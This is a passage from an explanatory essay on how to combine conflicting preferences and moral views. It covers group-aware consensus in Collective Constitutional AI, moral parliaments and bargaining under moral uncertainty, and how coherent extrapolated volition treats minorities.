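where each term is the estimated chance that a member of that group agrees. This is similar to the Nash product, but with levels of agreement in place of gains over a fallback, and each group counts once regardless of its size.

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the large group and 50% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall and a score of 0.475. A statement that 78% of each group accepts has less support overall but a higher score, 0.61. Small and colleagues say the measure helps protect people from the "tyranny of the majority".

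*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used this score to choose principles for a language model. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, collaborated on the project. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, how an AI chatbot should behave. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, leaving 275.

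The votes produced two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates, and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement included scored 0.723. Since no group's agreement can exceed 100%, at least 72.3% of each group had to accept a statement, so slightly more than a quarter of the smaller group could keep any principle out.

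*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern. Whether the objection is fair depends on how dissenters are spread across the groups. Suppose a tenth of all participants reject a principle that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, the principle scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. If they all belong to a group with a third of the participants, they make up 30% of it, and the principle scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and is excluded. The measure protects a minority only if its members also vote alike on enough other statements for the software to group them together.

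Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But these results are mainly evidence about the principles, which overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, rather than about the formula that selected them. Participants agreed with each other on most statements, so a simple vote count would probably have selected many of the same principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

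There is little direct evidence on whether people feel that Polis represents them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) with a nationally representative sample. In that trial, participants felt better represented by a summary from a method based on social choice theory than by the summary from Polis.

### Who draws the groups

Dividing people into groups differently can change which statement wins, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B accept one statement, while 65% of A and 80% of B accept another. Multiplying the acceptance rates gives the first statement a win of 0.54 to 0.52. If the software splits B into two halves with the same acceptance rates as before, B's rate counts twice, and the second statement wins by 0.42 to 0.32.

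Gelauff's analysis of 119 Polis conversations suggests that this is a practical problem. The software always divides participants into at least two groups, even when there may be no division worth drawing. It also starts each calculation from the result of the last one. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got the number Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations, and in most of the others he got a higher one. He does not claim that his numbers are more accurate. The organisers also influence the groups, because they write the first statements (a median of 23 per conversation) and decide which of the participants' statements to allow. If many of the statements are about taxes, Polis will tend to group people by their views on tax.

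One alternative is to score a statement by the lower of the two groups' levels of agreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) does this with Polis data and finds that the results closely track the product. An advantage of the minimum is that it stays the same when a group with 60% agreement splits into two halves with 60% agreement each. It can still change if the halves have different levels of agreement.

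The square-root rule would give groups a reason to split. A group of 10,000 has a weight of 100, but four groups of 2,500 have 50 each, or 200 in total. Seat allocation in the European Parliament creates the same incentive. If Germany's sixteen states were separate EU members, the six-seat minimum alone would give them the 96 seats Germany has now, and the larger states would get more than the minimum. Any rule that gives small groups more weight per head rewards splitting, unless someone can stop the parts from acting together. Weights proportional to population would remove this incentive, but small groups would lose their extra weight.

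Splitting a group can be legitimate. Barberà and Jackson find that dividing a population into smaller districts can raise or lower total welfare, because delegates of small districts know better what their voters want but each has less influence. A single district containing everyone and a separate district for every person both amount to direct democracy, so the welfare losses occur with district sizes between these extremes. The four groups of 2,500 may deserve separate votes if they disagree with each other. But if they always vote together, they are one block, and Barberà and Jackson's argument for square-root weights does not apply to them.

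Fixing the groups in advance prevents strategic splitting but requires someone to choose them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025) looks for statements with a high minimum level of agreement across defined demographic groups. It adds statements found by a second method, which learns how people differ from their ratings and is adapted from Community Notes, a system for rating notes on social media posts. Using both methods reduces dependence on one set of group definitions. A constitution cannot easily do the same, because its groups must be defined before they can use a veto. In Northern Ireland, Assembly members who register as neither unionist nor nationalist count towards an overall majority, but not towards the support that a petition requires from each community.

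## The moral parliament

A person who finds several moral theories plausible can face an internal conflict like the ones between voters when the theories recommend different actions. Philosophers call her morally uncertain, and they call her degree of belief in a theory her *credence* in it.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She divides her credence between four views, which permit different meals:

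| Meal | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates' welfare counts too (30%) | All animals' welfare counts (10%) | Eating pork is always wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she will eat the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. Her choice under this rule also depends on how finely she divides her theories. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism would have to follow egoism if she split utilitarianism into ten slightly different versions with 9% each. Kira could instead choose the meal most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%. But neither rule accounts for the stakes. If only human welfare counts, Kira would just enjoy the curry a little less, whereas on the other views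 eating the pie may be seriously wrong.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule that takes stakes into account. They call an option's utility according to a theory its choiceworthiness. To find an option's *expected choiceworthiness*, a person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with theories in place of people and credences as the weights. Newberry and Ord think this rule would probably lead Kira to choose the curry.

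Its defenders argue that expected utility is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so we should handle moral uncertainty the same way. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that the two cases differ because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while rival moral theories may have no common unit.

A variation on one of their examples shows how much the unit matters. Ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can block either shaft, which saves the animals inside and drowns the others, or block neither, which saves five giraffes and 11 canaries. She is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it matters a quarter as much. The last three columns give the expected choiceworthiness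 of each option for three ways of converting between the two views:

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Giraffes worth the same on both views | Canaries worth the same on both views | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 15.0 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 | 15.0 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 7.75 | 11.9 | 23.5 | 15.8 |

If a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, she should save the canaries. If a canary's life has the same value on both views, Kagan's numbers all become four times as large, and she should save the giraffes. Singer and Kagan disagree only about how the animals compare with each other, and neither view implies which conversion she should use.

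### Fanaticism

Even if we could compare the stakes, a theory with very little credence might decide everything. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room, and there is an even chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. The robot's designers give 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. They give 1% to a duty-based theory, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is then

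- left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

so the robot goes right, against a theory that its designers are 99% sure of.

Some people accept results of this kind. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) suggest that someone who is almost certain that only consequences matter might still reasonably refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good. They find it less reasonable for someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing to devote their life to insects merely because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. They leave open whether fanaticism is a fault. Nick Beckstead has argued that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism must sometimes reject a tiny reduction in the chance of a good outcome, however much better the outcome would become.

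Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by their median score, with each theory weighted by its credence. In the robot's case, the median for each room is the utilitarian score, so the robot goes left. With only two theories, however, the median is always the score from the theory with more than half the credence, even if that theory has only 51% and scores the options almost equally.

### Normalising by variance

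Another way to limit both problems is to rescale the theories' utilities before adding them up. *Variance normalisation* does this so that each theory's utilities have the same variance, or spread around their average, across a person's options. Newberry and Ord report that Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord found this the most promising way of giving theories an equal say.

In the robot's case, normalisation changes the utilitarian scores to 1 for the left room and −1 for the right, and the duty-based scores to −1 and 1. The left room now wins, with a total of 0.98 against −0.98 for the right. In the mine, normalisation roughly doubles Kagan's numbers, and the rescuer should block neither shaft.

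The normalisation behind the robot's result has a drawback. When there are only two options, it gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option with more credence behind it always wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism. She likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food, so it seems sensible for her to avoid meat. But if she normalises across these two options alone, she should eat it. Szabo and colleagues add that very large numbers can be part of what a theory claims, as with an absolute ban on torture, so rescaling them misrepresents the theory.

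The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether only humans matter morally:

| Proposal | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

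If he has equal credence in the two views and considers only the first three proposals, variance normalisation selects the disease project. Adding a fourth proposal, to inject rats, changes the selection to cash. The rat proposal's score of −50 increases the spread in the first column, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other three proposals on that view. He can avoid this if, before measuring the variance, he removes any option that is worse than another on every theory.

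### Delegates, bargains and votes

Nick Bostrom doubted that people could simply put moral uncertainty into expected utility theory. In a 2009 blog post, Bostrom pointed out that many moral theories reject the idea that we should always maximise expected utility. His alternative, which he first suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord, was an imaginary parliament. Newberry and Ord set it out in detail:

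1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Kira's parliament of 100 has 40, 30, 10 and 20 members for her four views.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, suggest new options or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote on each issue.
4. The person does what the parliament decides.

Under ordinary plurality voting, 51 delegates for one theory could ignore all the others. Newberry and Ord therefore favour *proportional-chances voting*, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Every vote then changes the odds, so even a small party has something to offer and a large one has a reason to bargain for it. In Kira's parliament, 60 delegates want to keep votes away from the pie, and ten want to keep them away from the clams. Hardly anyone strongly objects to the curry,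 so Newberry and Ord expect it to win.

A real lottery would occasionally select an option that almost everyone rejects. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. The delegates are imaginary, so the person can suppose that they never find out there is no lottery.

Newberry and Ord also think the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose each of two theories scores its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 1, and both score a compromise at 6. Expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise only if neither theory has more than about 56% of the weight. Delegates split 60 to 40 could still agree to give the compromise 80% of the votes and the larger party's favourite 20%, since each side's expected score would be higher than without a deal.

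But if the compromise scored only 5 on both theories, expected choiceworthiness would never select it, and delegates who expect a lottery would have little reason to vote for it. A lottery between the two favourites is worth 5.5 to each side when they have equal numbers of delegates, and more than that to the larger side when they don't.

### A trade between two issues

Ruth has 90% credence in a utilitarian view and 10% in a duty-based view on which eating animals is a grave wrong. She has to decide whether to eat meat, and whether her savings should go to malaria nets or to her family. The table shows how much each group of delegates would gain by getting its way:

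| Delegates | Diet | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 90 utilitarian | 1 (eat meat) | 20 (nets) |
| 10 duty-based | 20 (avoid meat) | 1 (family) |

Without a deal, the utilitarian delegates have a 90% chance of winning each issue and can expect 0.9 from meat and 18 from savings, or 18.9 in total. The duty-based delegates can expect 2 from meat and 0.1 from savings, or 2.1 in total. If each side gives the other all its votes on the issue it cares less about, Ruth avoids meat and buys nets, and both sides get 20. The 10% view wins the issue that matters most to it because the utilitarian delegates gain 2 from its ten votes on savings and lose only 0.9 by giving up their own 90 votes on meat.

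However, the duty-based delegates would still gain from trading all ten of their votes on savings for only one vote on meat. Proportional-chances voting gives a small party votes that others want, but it doesn't determine how many votes the party gets in return.

### Nash bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fill this gap by leaving out the vote and using Nash's solution, with each theory's gain raised to the power of its credence. For Ruth, the parliament would maximise

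(u₁ − d₁)^0.9 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.1,

with the utilitarian view as the first party and the duty-based view as the second. As in bargains between people, there is no need to compare units. Dividing a theory into identical copies makes no difference to the result.

She does need a fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that theories bargain only metaphorically, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. The fallback could be the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that gives each theory a chance of deciding equal to its credence, or doing nothing. In Ruth's case, the worst result for each view is 0, and using those results as the fallback leads to the full trade. If the fallback is the lottery worth 18.9 and 2.1, the solution gives the duty-based view only about a 30% chance of winning on meat.

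The fallback can even bring fanaticism back. For example, a theory with 99% credence might lose 200 times as much from the fallback as from giving way, while its rival, with 1% credence, would lose no more from the fallback than from giving way. The Nash solution then selects exactly what the 1% theory recommends, because failed bargaining would be so much worse for the 99% theory than giving way.

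The result also depends on whether Ruth considers her decisions together. If she bargains over each one separately and the fallback is the worst result for each view, the duty-based view gets a 10% chance of getting its way on meat and a 10% chance on savings, so the trade that both views favour no longer happens. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious fault, because nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem, and it can also produce Condorcet's cycles when it compares options two at a time.

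Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the numbers in Ruth's table are comparable. Avoiding meat scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 against 0.9 for eating it, and nets score 18 against 0.1. She therefore makes the same choices whether she considers the issues separately or together. But if she can't compare the numbers and normalises each issue separately, she follows the 90% view on both.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns a philanthropist who is torn between a charity for poor people and one for animals. Many people in his position want to divide the money. If each pound does the same amount of good as the last, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving it all to one charity, unless the two tie. Nash bargaining, with the worst result for each theory as the fallback, can justify dividing the money in proportion to his credences. But under the same method, a lottery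 that gives the whole sum to one charity, with his credences as the odds, is just as good. People who like to divide their donations would probably not be equally happy with the lottery, so the Nash solution does not explain their preference very well.

In the 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness with some form of normalisation. In the published version (2024), they leave open which approach is better.

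### Rethink Priorities' tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users try different rules on the same disagreement. A user chooses some worldviews and gives each a number of delegates. Each worldview has settings for the importance of various things, such as animals, future people or avoiding risk. Each project has settings that estimate how much good of each kind it does. The software combines these settings to calculate each project's utility under each worldview, then divides a budget using the rule the user selects.

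In one test, the delegates represented members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind, based on a 2019 survey. Expected choiceworthiness gave the money to projects on shrimp welfare and risks from AI, while approval voting spread it over many causes. Rethink Priorities concluded that no single set of projects was clearly best.

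Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, apply the tool to three problems in bioethics. They invent six participants with different worldviews, including a utilitarian, a libertarian and a follower of the "rule of rescue", which puts people in immediate danger first. In one case, a local government divides a COVID-19 grant between air filters in schools, enforcing mask mandates, antiviral drugs for severe cases, research on a better vaccine, and outreach to encourage use of existing vaccines. With equal representation and no diminishing returns, the rules gave these results:

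| Rule | Allocation |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Everything to vaccine research |
| Borda's method | Everything to vaccine outreach |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach only |
| Each worldview spends its own sixth | Every project except mask mandates |
| Maximin | Fairly even across all five |

Expected choiceworthiness selected research because two worldviews favoured it very strongly. Outreach won under Borda's method because it ranked fairly high on every worldview. Only half the delegates approved of the allocation that won the approval vote, so the result was not a consensus.

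The results also depend on whether additional money does less and less good. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (Clatterbuck, 2025) reports that with diminishing returns, expected choiceworthiness gives only slightly more than half the budget to the two vaccine projects, and maximin shifts towards antivirals. When Clatterbuck and colleagues added delegates for the two worldviews that most favoured vaccine research, nearly all the rules selected it, but allocations under the bargaining methods changed less because small worldviews kept their shares of the budget.

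The same six worldviews also judged projects in maternal and global health. In the global health case, voting narrowly favoured malaria treatment for adults over prevention for children. When each worldview spent its own share of the money, most still went to fighting malaria, but some went to health infrastructure and some to cash payments, which the libertarian worldview liked best.

These cases show how much allocations depend on the rule, but they are not evidence about which health policy is best. The researchers invented the participants and assumed that someone who valued everything the projects achieved would judge them all to do equal amounts of good. The tool also adds up different kinds of value, so it represents absolute prohibitions poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking people which rules they find fair, which the simulations cannot show.

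### Hedging and fairness

Letting each worldview spend its own share resembles what Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality. They imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide her fortune in proportion to her credence in each theory.

Proportionality can fail badly when projects interfere with each other. If Jane is equally torn between a view that favours more births and one that opposes all births, dividing her money between fertility treatment and contraception achieves nothing on balance. Malaria nets would be better on both views, so Kaczmarek and colleagues would have the theories bargain and give all the money to nets. In the mine, using half the bricks on each shaft would kill every animal. If that is the fallback, the Nash product is 100 for saving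 the giraffes, 100 for saving the canaries and 124 for blocking neither shaft, however we convert between the views.

Bargains of this kind are rare in Rethink Priorities' tool, where worldviews that fail to agree each spend their own money. Two worldviews with equal budgets will pool them on a shared second choice only if each considers it more than half as good as its favourite. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* notes that this fallback suits a single person less well than an organisation whose departments control their own budgets, because a person's beliefs have no budgets of their own.

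That difference matters for whether a minority worldview should ever get more weight than its credence. A morally uncertain person is hedging against the possibility that she is wrong. If she has 10% credence in a view but gives it 30% of the delegates, she is acting as though it were more likely to be true than she thinks. If she suspects that she underrates unfamiliar views, she should raise her credence in them. She has no reason to give a view extra weight just because few other people hold it. Ruth's duty-based view wins on meat without any extra delegates, because it gives up the savings.

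Giving extra weight to theories with low credence would also reward splitting theories, just as it rewards splitting countries. With square-root weights, a theory with 90% credence and one with 10% would get about 75% and 25% of the delegates. If Ruth then divided the first theory into ten versions with 9% credence each, they would together get about 90% of the delegates, even though her beliefs hadn't changed. Allocating delegates in proportion to credence avoids this.

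Fairness may justify giving a minority extra influence when the parties are people. If one member of a ten-person council loses every vote, she can complain that her colleagues never give way to her, and they might owe her more than a tenth of the influence on something that matters greatly to her. Kira's 10% view is not a person, so she does not treat it unfairly if she never orders the curry. She may wrong the clams if the view is true, but that is a reason to hedge, and her credence already reflects how likely the view is to be true.

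The council also cannot use Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery, since they concede that real delegates would eventually realize it was fake. To give its members the same incentive to bargain, the council would have to hold a real lottery. When bargaining failed, a policy that only 10% of members had voted for would have about a 10% chance of being carried out.

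## Coherent extrapolated volition and its treatment of minorities

A council has to combine the views its members hold now, including views that rest on mistakes. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky first proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, which would instead combine the views people would hold if they knew more and reasoned better. As he describes it in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an extremely powerful AI would work out what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would then act on those wishes to the extent that most people would share them.

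We often extrapolate one another's wishes. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you may bring her lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew. Better self-knowledge can also change what people want. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly for everyone's good, might stop if he saw how much of his motivation was bitterness towards people who wear them.

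The requirement of coherence limits what the AI may do. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would still object to that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would still disagree about them. According to *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, which quotes the 2004 proposal at length, the AI would need more consensus to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to steer it away from one. This protects a minority against new projects that it strongly opposes. It is less helpful to a minority that wants to end something most people already do, because the practice continues if the AI leaves it alone.

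Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for anyone's first attempt at building such an AI, because it would be too hard to get right. He thinks the first one should carry out limited tasks, and he proposes CEV as a next step that people could agree on in advance.

### Why every living human counts equally

Yudkowsky's main reason for including everyone is that people who disagree about values might still agree on a procedure. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to settle it. Before anyone knows what the AI will conclude, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that it should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own. Including everyone is an obvious option for them all to agree on.

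He also describes CEV as an attempt not to be a "jerk" to the people the programmers could have left out. The programmers may also be wrong about what is good. He suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent AI and given it their own values, it might have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle.

His list includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. He argues that extrapolated humans will decide to protect animals if we ought to care about them, and that animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange. He recognises that similar arguments would support extrapolating only the people who build the AI, so he relies on the further point that animals and the dead can't withdraw their support or fight for control.

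Infants and isolated tribes can't do so either. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring dead ones, and partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes. Many living animals will be present too, so these reasons do not explain very well why he includes only humans.

Someone also has to fix the date on which the AI counts people. Commenters on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* point out that if the AI counted whoever was alive at some later time, people could gain influence by having children with similar values or by killing their opponents.

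### Whether idealised people would agree

Some philosophers have argued that fully rational people must want the same things. On Michael Smith's view, a rational person's desires have a justification that other people could recognise. Suppose two advisers have the same information and reason equally well, but rank some options differently. Neither could then regard her ranking as justified to the other, so at least one of them is not fully rational.

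Adler replies that the concept of rationality does not clearly require this. In a tradition that goes back to David Hume, rational preferences only have to be consistent. Adler's example is Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. A well-informed opponent could explain his view in the same way. Adler thinks it is reasonable to side with either Smith or Hume.

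Whether idealised advisers agree may also depend on the question. It is hard to believe that any of them would prefer the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of ten, but they could more easily disagree about whether it is worse to injure a group of people or to take away much of their freedom.

Adler then asks how to combine the advisers' rankings if those rankings could differ in any way. Unlike Arrow, he allows the combined ranking to leave some options unranked. He requires the rule to respect unanimous preferences, count all advisers equally, and rank two options only by how the advisers rank those two (Arrow's independence condition). He proves that only one rule meets these requirements when there are three or more options. This *Unanimity Rule* ranks one option at least as high as another only if every adviser does. If the three groups in the health department's example kept their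 rankings after idealisation, the rule could not rank any of the three policies against each other.

Majority voting becomes possible again if the advisers' disagreements follow certain patterns, for instance if they all place the options on a single line and prefer whatever lies closer to their own favourite. But Adler also considers requiring a rule to treat two choices alike whenever the advisers' rankings have the same pattern. Under this requirement, if any pattern of disagreement is possible for even one choice of each size, the Unanimity Rule applies to every choice among three or more options.

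The first of two ways out is to give up the independence condition, which would allow Borda's method. Adler thinks this condition fits ordinary moral thought, but he suggests we might abandon it because the Unanimity Rule leaves so much unranked.

The second is to count how strongly each adviser prefers an option. Adler doubts that we can compare the strength of moral preferences between people. We can tell Ron to spend his money treating his headaches instead of buying a bigger television, because this will make more difference to his life, but it would be odd to tell him to donate to one charity instead of another because it will give him more moral satisfaction. However, people call some wrongs much worse than others, which suggests that moral preferences have degrees, at least within one person's view.

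The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would combine the values people have now instead of extrapolating them. People could then check whether the AI had understood their values, which they could not do with the values of their idealised selves. Minority views would also not be lost in an extrapolation that their holders cannot inspect. But the AI would inherit everyone's factual mistakes and prejudices, and it would still need a rule for combining conflicting values.

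### A parliament or a weighted sum

Yudkowsky says CEV does not have to be a majority vote. He refers to Bostrom's moral parliament, where a few people with a strong extrapolated preference could outweigh many with a weak one. Vegans, for example, would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. He expects that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. He thinks it fair that vegans would have to use some of their influence on this, since the programmers have no special reason to favour them.

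AlexMennen's post on Harsanyi's theorem leads to combining preferences with a formula instead of a parliament. The theorem shows that an AI that satisfies the axioms of expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, provided everyone agrees about at least one pair of options. He argues that under any other rule the AI might choose something everyone considers worse.

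The discussion below the post includes an example. Suppose options A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for Ann, and 4, 1 and 0 for Bob. A coin toss decides whether the AI must choose between A and B or between B and C. Under maximin, it chooses B in both cases, so Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 1. If it maximises the sum, it chooses A in the first case and C in the second, so they each have an expected utility of 2.

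The theorem gives minorities little protection because it does not specify the weights. AlexMennen concedes that an AI could meet his conditions while giving one person all the weight, and that developers could choose a scale that favours their own utilities.

One commenter objects that a fair AI might have to break the axioms. Suppose one agent wants only to turn 90% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants only to turn 90% of it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. An AI that promised to leave neither worse off than fighting would could not just make paperclips, but it could toss a coin and give each a 50% chance. As in Diamond's example of fair chances, the axioms do not allow it to prefer the toss to both possible results. An AI that maximised an equally weighted sum would be indifferent, and any difference in the weights would make it choose one side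 for certain.

The agents could instead toss a coin before they build the AI, then build it to give the winner what it wants. This satisfies the axioms and gives both agents a fair chance, but the fairness comes from their agreement to toss the coin rather than from the sum that the AI maximises.

### Cederborg's tests

In January 2025, Thomas Cederborg tested how several rules that an AI might use to combine values would treat people whom others want to hurt.

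A *Condorcet rule* selects any option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. Suppose 51% of people share a favourite outcome in which the AI hurts the other 49%, but only mildly prefer it to the same outcome without the harm. The 51% vote for it over every alternative, so any Condorcet rule selects it, however much the minority suffers. The minority can't bargain either, because the majority already gets the outcome it likes best.

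The test assumes that this majority would still want to hurt others after learning more, and that its members agree about the rest of the future. If they had different plans, there might be no outcome that beats all others. The example shows why CEV needs some way to measure how strong objections are, but it doesn't directly refute Yudkowsky's version, in which strong objections can outweigh mild wishes.

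If utilities are rescaled to have the same variance and then added up, one person who values only a single outcome can defeat everyone else. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, all with equal weight, and she gives her favourite a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation of her utilities is about 1/√*N*, so rescaling it to 1 increases the gap between her favourite and everything else to about √*N*. For someone who gives half the outcomes 1 and the other half 0, the gap is only 2. With a million outcomes, she counts for as much as 500 such people. With more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ outcomes, she outweighs eight billion of them.

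These numbers depend on weighting every outcome equally and on how finely the programmers distinguish outcomes. The programmers could prevent the problem by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that she could never outweigh two people who each stood to lose as much as she stood to gain. This would also help the 49% in the first test, if the harm took up most of their range and the majority's mild wish took up only a small part of theirs. But as in the health department's example, rescaling to a common range ignores real differences in how much people have at stake.

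Cederborg also tested stochastic voting, in which chance decides whose choice wins. Under this system, whoever threatens the worst harm gains most. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits him with an earlier version of this argument, about a parliament whose members bargain knowing that a randomly chosen member will decide if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad for the others as a heaven would be good. If bargaining fails, the others expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore be better off giving the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to create the hell.

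If the others' utility is proportional to the share of resources they keep, the most that the 1% can demand rises with the harm they would do:

| Harm to each other person, in heavens | Others' expected utility without a deal | Largest share the 1% can demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 100% |

Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback. He adds that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to build CEV. The argument does not count against every parliament. If the fallback gave nobody the power to use the AI against others, wanting to hurt people would give a group much less bargaining power, though some groups can do harm without an AI.

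Cederborg objects to what might seem the safest fallback, a rule that lets the AI make only changes that benefit someone and leave nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that this rule permits nothing, because someone will consider any given change worse. A commenter on AlexMennen's post gives the example of a kidnapper who gets much of his utility from keeping a slave. Freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off, so the rule forbids it.

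The AI could ignore preferences about other people's lives, so that a stranger who enjoys the slave's misery has no veto. The kidnapper might still have a veto, because he would lose the slave's labour. The programmers could avoid this by measuring gains and losses from a starting point where nobody owns anyone. But they would then be deciding what people are entitled to before the AI combines anyone's values.

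### Values that are indifferent to suffering

A majority can cause enormous suffering without being hostile. In *CEV*, Tomasik calls the choice of whose minds to extrapolate arbitrary, and asks why the AI should include living humans but not animals, the dead or people who might have been born. He also worries that people's extrapolated values would include projects that cause suffering as a side effect. Some people want to spread life through the universe or preserve wild nature despite the pain it contains, and some might run simulations of the past with vast numbers of insects that die soon after birth. He isn't sure that insects can suffer, but estimates that there are about 10¹⁸ of them on Earth.

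Defenders of CEV reply that few people want animals to suffer. They say that most people just want hamburgers, which a superintelligent AI could supply without hurting animals. They also expect that people who understood the scale of suffering in nature would stop wanting to preserve nature. Tomasik answers that some ecologists have thought carefully about this suffering and still want to preserve nature. Another critic in the same discussion complains that defenders can meet any objection by claiming that wiser people would want something else, and that they rarely give reasons for this claim.

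Whether a strongly opposed minority could prevent such projects depends on how much everyone else wants them. Suppose the AI adds up utilities, and 5% of people would each lose 100 if it spread wild animals to other planets. For every 100 people, the minority loses 500. If each of the other 95 gains 2, their total gain is 190 and the minority wins. If each gains 6, the total is 570 and the majority wins. Either way, the animals' own suffering counts only through the people who care about it. If the majority won and the AI acted on that result forever, counting humans equally would have locked in the majority's indifference to that suffering.

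Tomasik originally concluded that people with unusual values should promote those values instead of CEV. He thought governments and companies would almost certainly never adopt CEV, and he doubted that his own cooperation would lead others to cooperate. He also suggested that a future in which an AI made only paperclips might contain less suffering than a future guided by humanity's values.

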